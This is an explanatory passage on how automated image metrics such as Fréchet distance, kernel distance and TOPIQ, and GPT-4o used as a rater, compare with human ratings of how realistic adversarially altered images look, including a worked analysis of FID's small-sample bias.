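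AdvPP is the clearest case of automated metrics failing to match human ratings. TOPIQ's correlation with the ratings was close to zero, and the other metrics did no better. AdvPP's images had the most ratings, so too few ratings cannot explain the mismatch. Possible explanations are the missing original image, a narrow range of edits, or the kind of edit itself.

Fezza's ratings were far more reliable than SCOOTER's. All eighteen of Fezza's participants rated every image, so a strict participant lowered all the averages by a similar amount and hardly affected their order. In SCOOTER, different participants rated different images, so a strict one lowered only some of the averages. MAD could hardly have reached a correlation of 0.973 with Fezza's averages unless their reliability was at least about 0.95.

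The limit also depends on how much the images vary. If all the images from an attack look about equally fake, most of the variation in their ratings comes from the raters, and r is low. A narrow range therefore lowers correlations in two ways, by making the images harder for the metric to rank and by making people's average ratings less reliable.

These explanations mean that the drop from 0.97 to below 0.5 is not a measure of how much the type of edit matters, but they do not show that metrics work for semantic edits. Measuring the effect of edit type would require the same people to rate noise and semantic edits at several matched strengths, with at least about ten ratings per picture. Only half of the people would see the originals.

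### The Fréchet distance

Full-reference metrics score one picture at a time. Distribution metrics instead compare a whole set of pictures with a set of real photographs, so they do not need an original for each picture. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which researchers use mainly to compare image generators. It passes every picture through an Inception network, which turns it into a list of features. It then compares the averages μ of the two sets and their covariance matrices Σ, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

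‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2)).

The letters r and g stand for the real set and the generated or altered set, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real photographs have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the altered ones have 6 and 3, the distance is 1² + 1² = 2. A lower distance is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match.

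*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a paper on image generators, calls automated metrics often indispensable when large human studies are impractical, but notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned whether one of them, FID, reflects visual quality. The main human evidence comes from *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), which tested 41 generators trained on four image collections. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. The researchers measured a generator's realism by how often people were wrong.

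FID did not correlate strongly with people's error rates, except on CIFAR-10's tiny images. On most of the datasets, people found diffusion models the most convincing, but generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that trains a generator against a network trained to detect its images, often got better FID scores. FID also penalises a lack of variety, but Stein and colleagues found that this did not explain the diffusion models' worse scores.

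They attribute much of the problem to the Inception network, which learned to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ignores features that this task doesn't require. On portraits, for example, the features it relied on most were often outside the face. When they kept the same distance formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without class labels, the results agreed much better with human judgments.

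### Why the attacks came out in reverse order

Fazlija and colleagues followed this advice and used DINOv2, but the Fréchet distance still did not match their participants' ratings. The table lists the attacks in order of how real people rated their pictures, from least to most. The kernel distance, like the Fréchet distance, is a distribution metric for which lower values are better.

| Attack | Altered pictures (approximate) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
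|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 |
| Uniform hue shift | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 |

The Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. By this measure, Natural Color Fool was the most realistic attack and AdvPP the least. Fazlija and colleagues take this as further support for the criticisms by Stein and colleagues. But Stein and colleagues mainly criticized the Inception network, and they found that the distance agreed with people when they used DINOv2. SCOOTER's result conflicts with that finding, possibly because of the size of the image sets.

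The usual estimate of the Fréchet distance is too high for small sets of pictures. The large version of DINOv2 represents each picture with 1,024 numbers, but a set of 241 pictures can vary in at most 240 independent directions. Its estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 784 directions, even if a larger set of similar pictures would vary there. The formula counts this missing variance as a difference between the sets.

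In an idealised case, all 1,024 features are independent, have a variance of 1 and follow the same normal distribution for altered and real pictures, so the true distance is zero. Even if the values for real pictures are known exactly, the expected estimate is about 100 from 2,735 altered pictures and about 1,100 from 241.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for normally distributed features this bias can grow in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of pictures. With 1,024 features, d² is about a million. The paper also cites an artificial example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order.

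Using sets of equal size would not fully solve the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019) show in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias also depends on the generator. They trained two GANs with the same design, and which one had the better FID depended on the number of images used to compute it.

Chong and Forsyth correct the bias using the fact that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pictures. Suppose the true distance is 100 and the bias is 300,000/n. A set of 1,000 pictures gives an estimate of 400, and a separate set of 2,000 gives 250. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first gives 2 × 250 − 400 = 100, the true distance. Chong and Forsyth fit a line to fifteen such estimates instead of using two. This works when n is large, but is unlikely to correct the estimate for a set with fewer pictures than features.

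In SCOOTER, the Fréchet distance tended to be larger for smaller sets of pictures, and its correlation with 1/n across the six attacks is about 0.95, where n is the number of pictures in a set. Each set contains only the pictures that fooled the victim model, and the more successful attacks tended to look less real, so the least realistic attacks generally had the largest sets and the least biased distances. This could reverse the ranking of attacks by realism even if the Fréchet distance were a good measure of realism in large sets.

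The bias probably does not account for all the differences. SCOOTER's altered pictures were made from the photographs in the real set, so the two sets share some random variation. This cancels part of the bias, but the published figures don't show how much. A useful control would compare sets of untouched photographs with each other, using sets as large as those for each attack.

The kernel distance is a partial check because its usual estimate does not have this bias. It compares the similarity of pictures within each set with their similarity across the two sets, and leaves out comparisons of a picture with itself. It did not reverse the order of the six attacks, and its rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.4, slightly higher than that of the average TOPIQ scores. This makes it more likely that the small sets caused much of the reversal, although six attacks are too few to show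 that either metric works.

The kernel distance ranks Natural Color Fool and cAdv above ACA and DiffAttack, but people preferred the latter two. DINOv2's training may explain this. The network learns to give similar features to different views of the same picture, which usually include random colour changes, so it treats a recoloured lizard as the same lizard. Features that ignore colour help it recognise objects but are poor for detecting an unrealistic red tint. All three colour attacks had kernel distances below 0.08.

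Fazlija and colleagues also combined eight automated scores by giving each attack points for its rank on every score. Natural Color Fool ranked first with 31 points, compared with 17 for AdvPP. Combining the scores did not correct their errors because several measure similar things. For example, four measure whether the altered and real images occupy the same regions of DINOv2's feature space, so they share any weakness in those features.

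### GPT-4o as a rater

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can rate a single picture without its original, as SCOOTER's participants did. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate all 2,966 photographs and 6,924 altered versions from −2 to +2, with one picture per request. Each rating cost about $0.0017, so even an attack that succeeded on every photograph would cost about $4.90 to evaluate.

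The table gives the results. A rating counts as correct if it is positive for a real photograph or negative for an altered one, so "unsure" always counts as incorrect.

| Pictures | Average rating by GPT-4o | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Uniform hue shift | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
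| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |

GPT-4o's average ratings put the attacks in roughly the same order as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. This is better than any of the metrics above, but it is again based on only six attacks. The main disagreement was over AdvPP, whose images GPT-4o rated as real on average and people rated as modified.

GPT-4o's low score of 29.5% partly reflects a general tendency to call pictures unmodified. It called at most 4.2% of the real photographs modified, and at that false-alarm rate its sensitivity (d′) for AdvPP was about 1.2. People's ratings imply a similar or slightly lower sensitivity of about 0.9, if the ratings varied as much in this experiment as in all six combined. GPT-4o may therefore have distinguished AdvPP's pictures from real photographs about as well as people did, while being far more likely to accept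 both as unmodified.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen. If it rates most of an attack's images as modified, people will probably notice the changes too, and a human study may be unnecessary. If it rates them as unmodified, researchers still need to ask people. Researchers should also have it rate untouched photographs to check for false alarms.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models, which may perform better. Their ratings would still need to be compared with people's, because a model that detects more edits does not necessarily detect the ones people notice.
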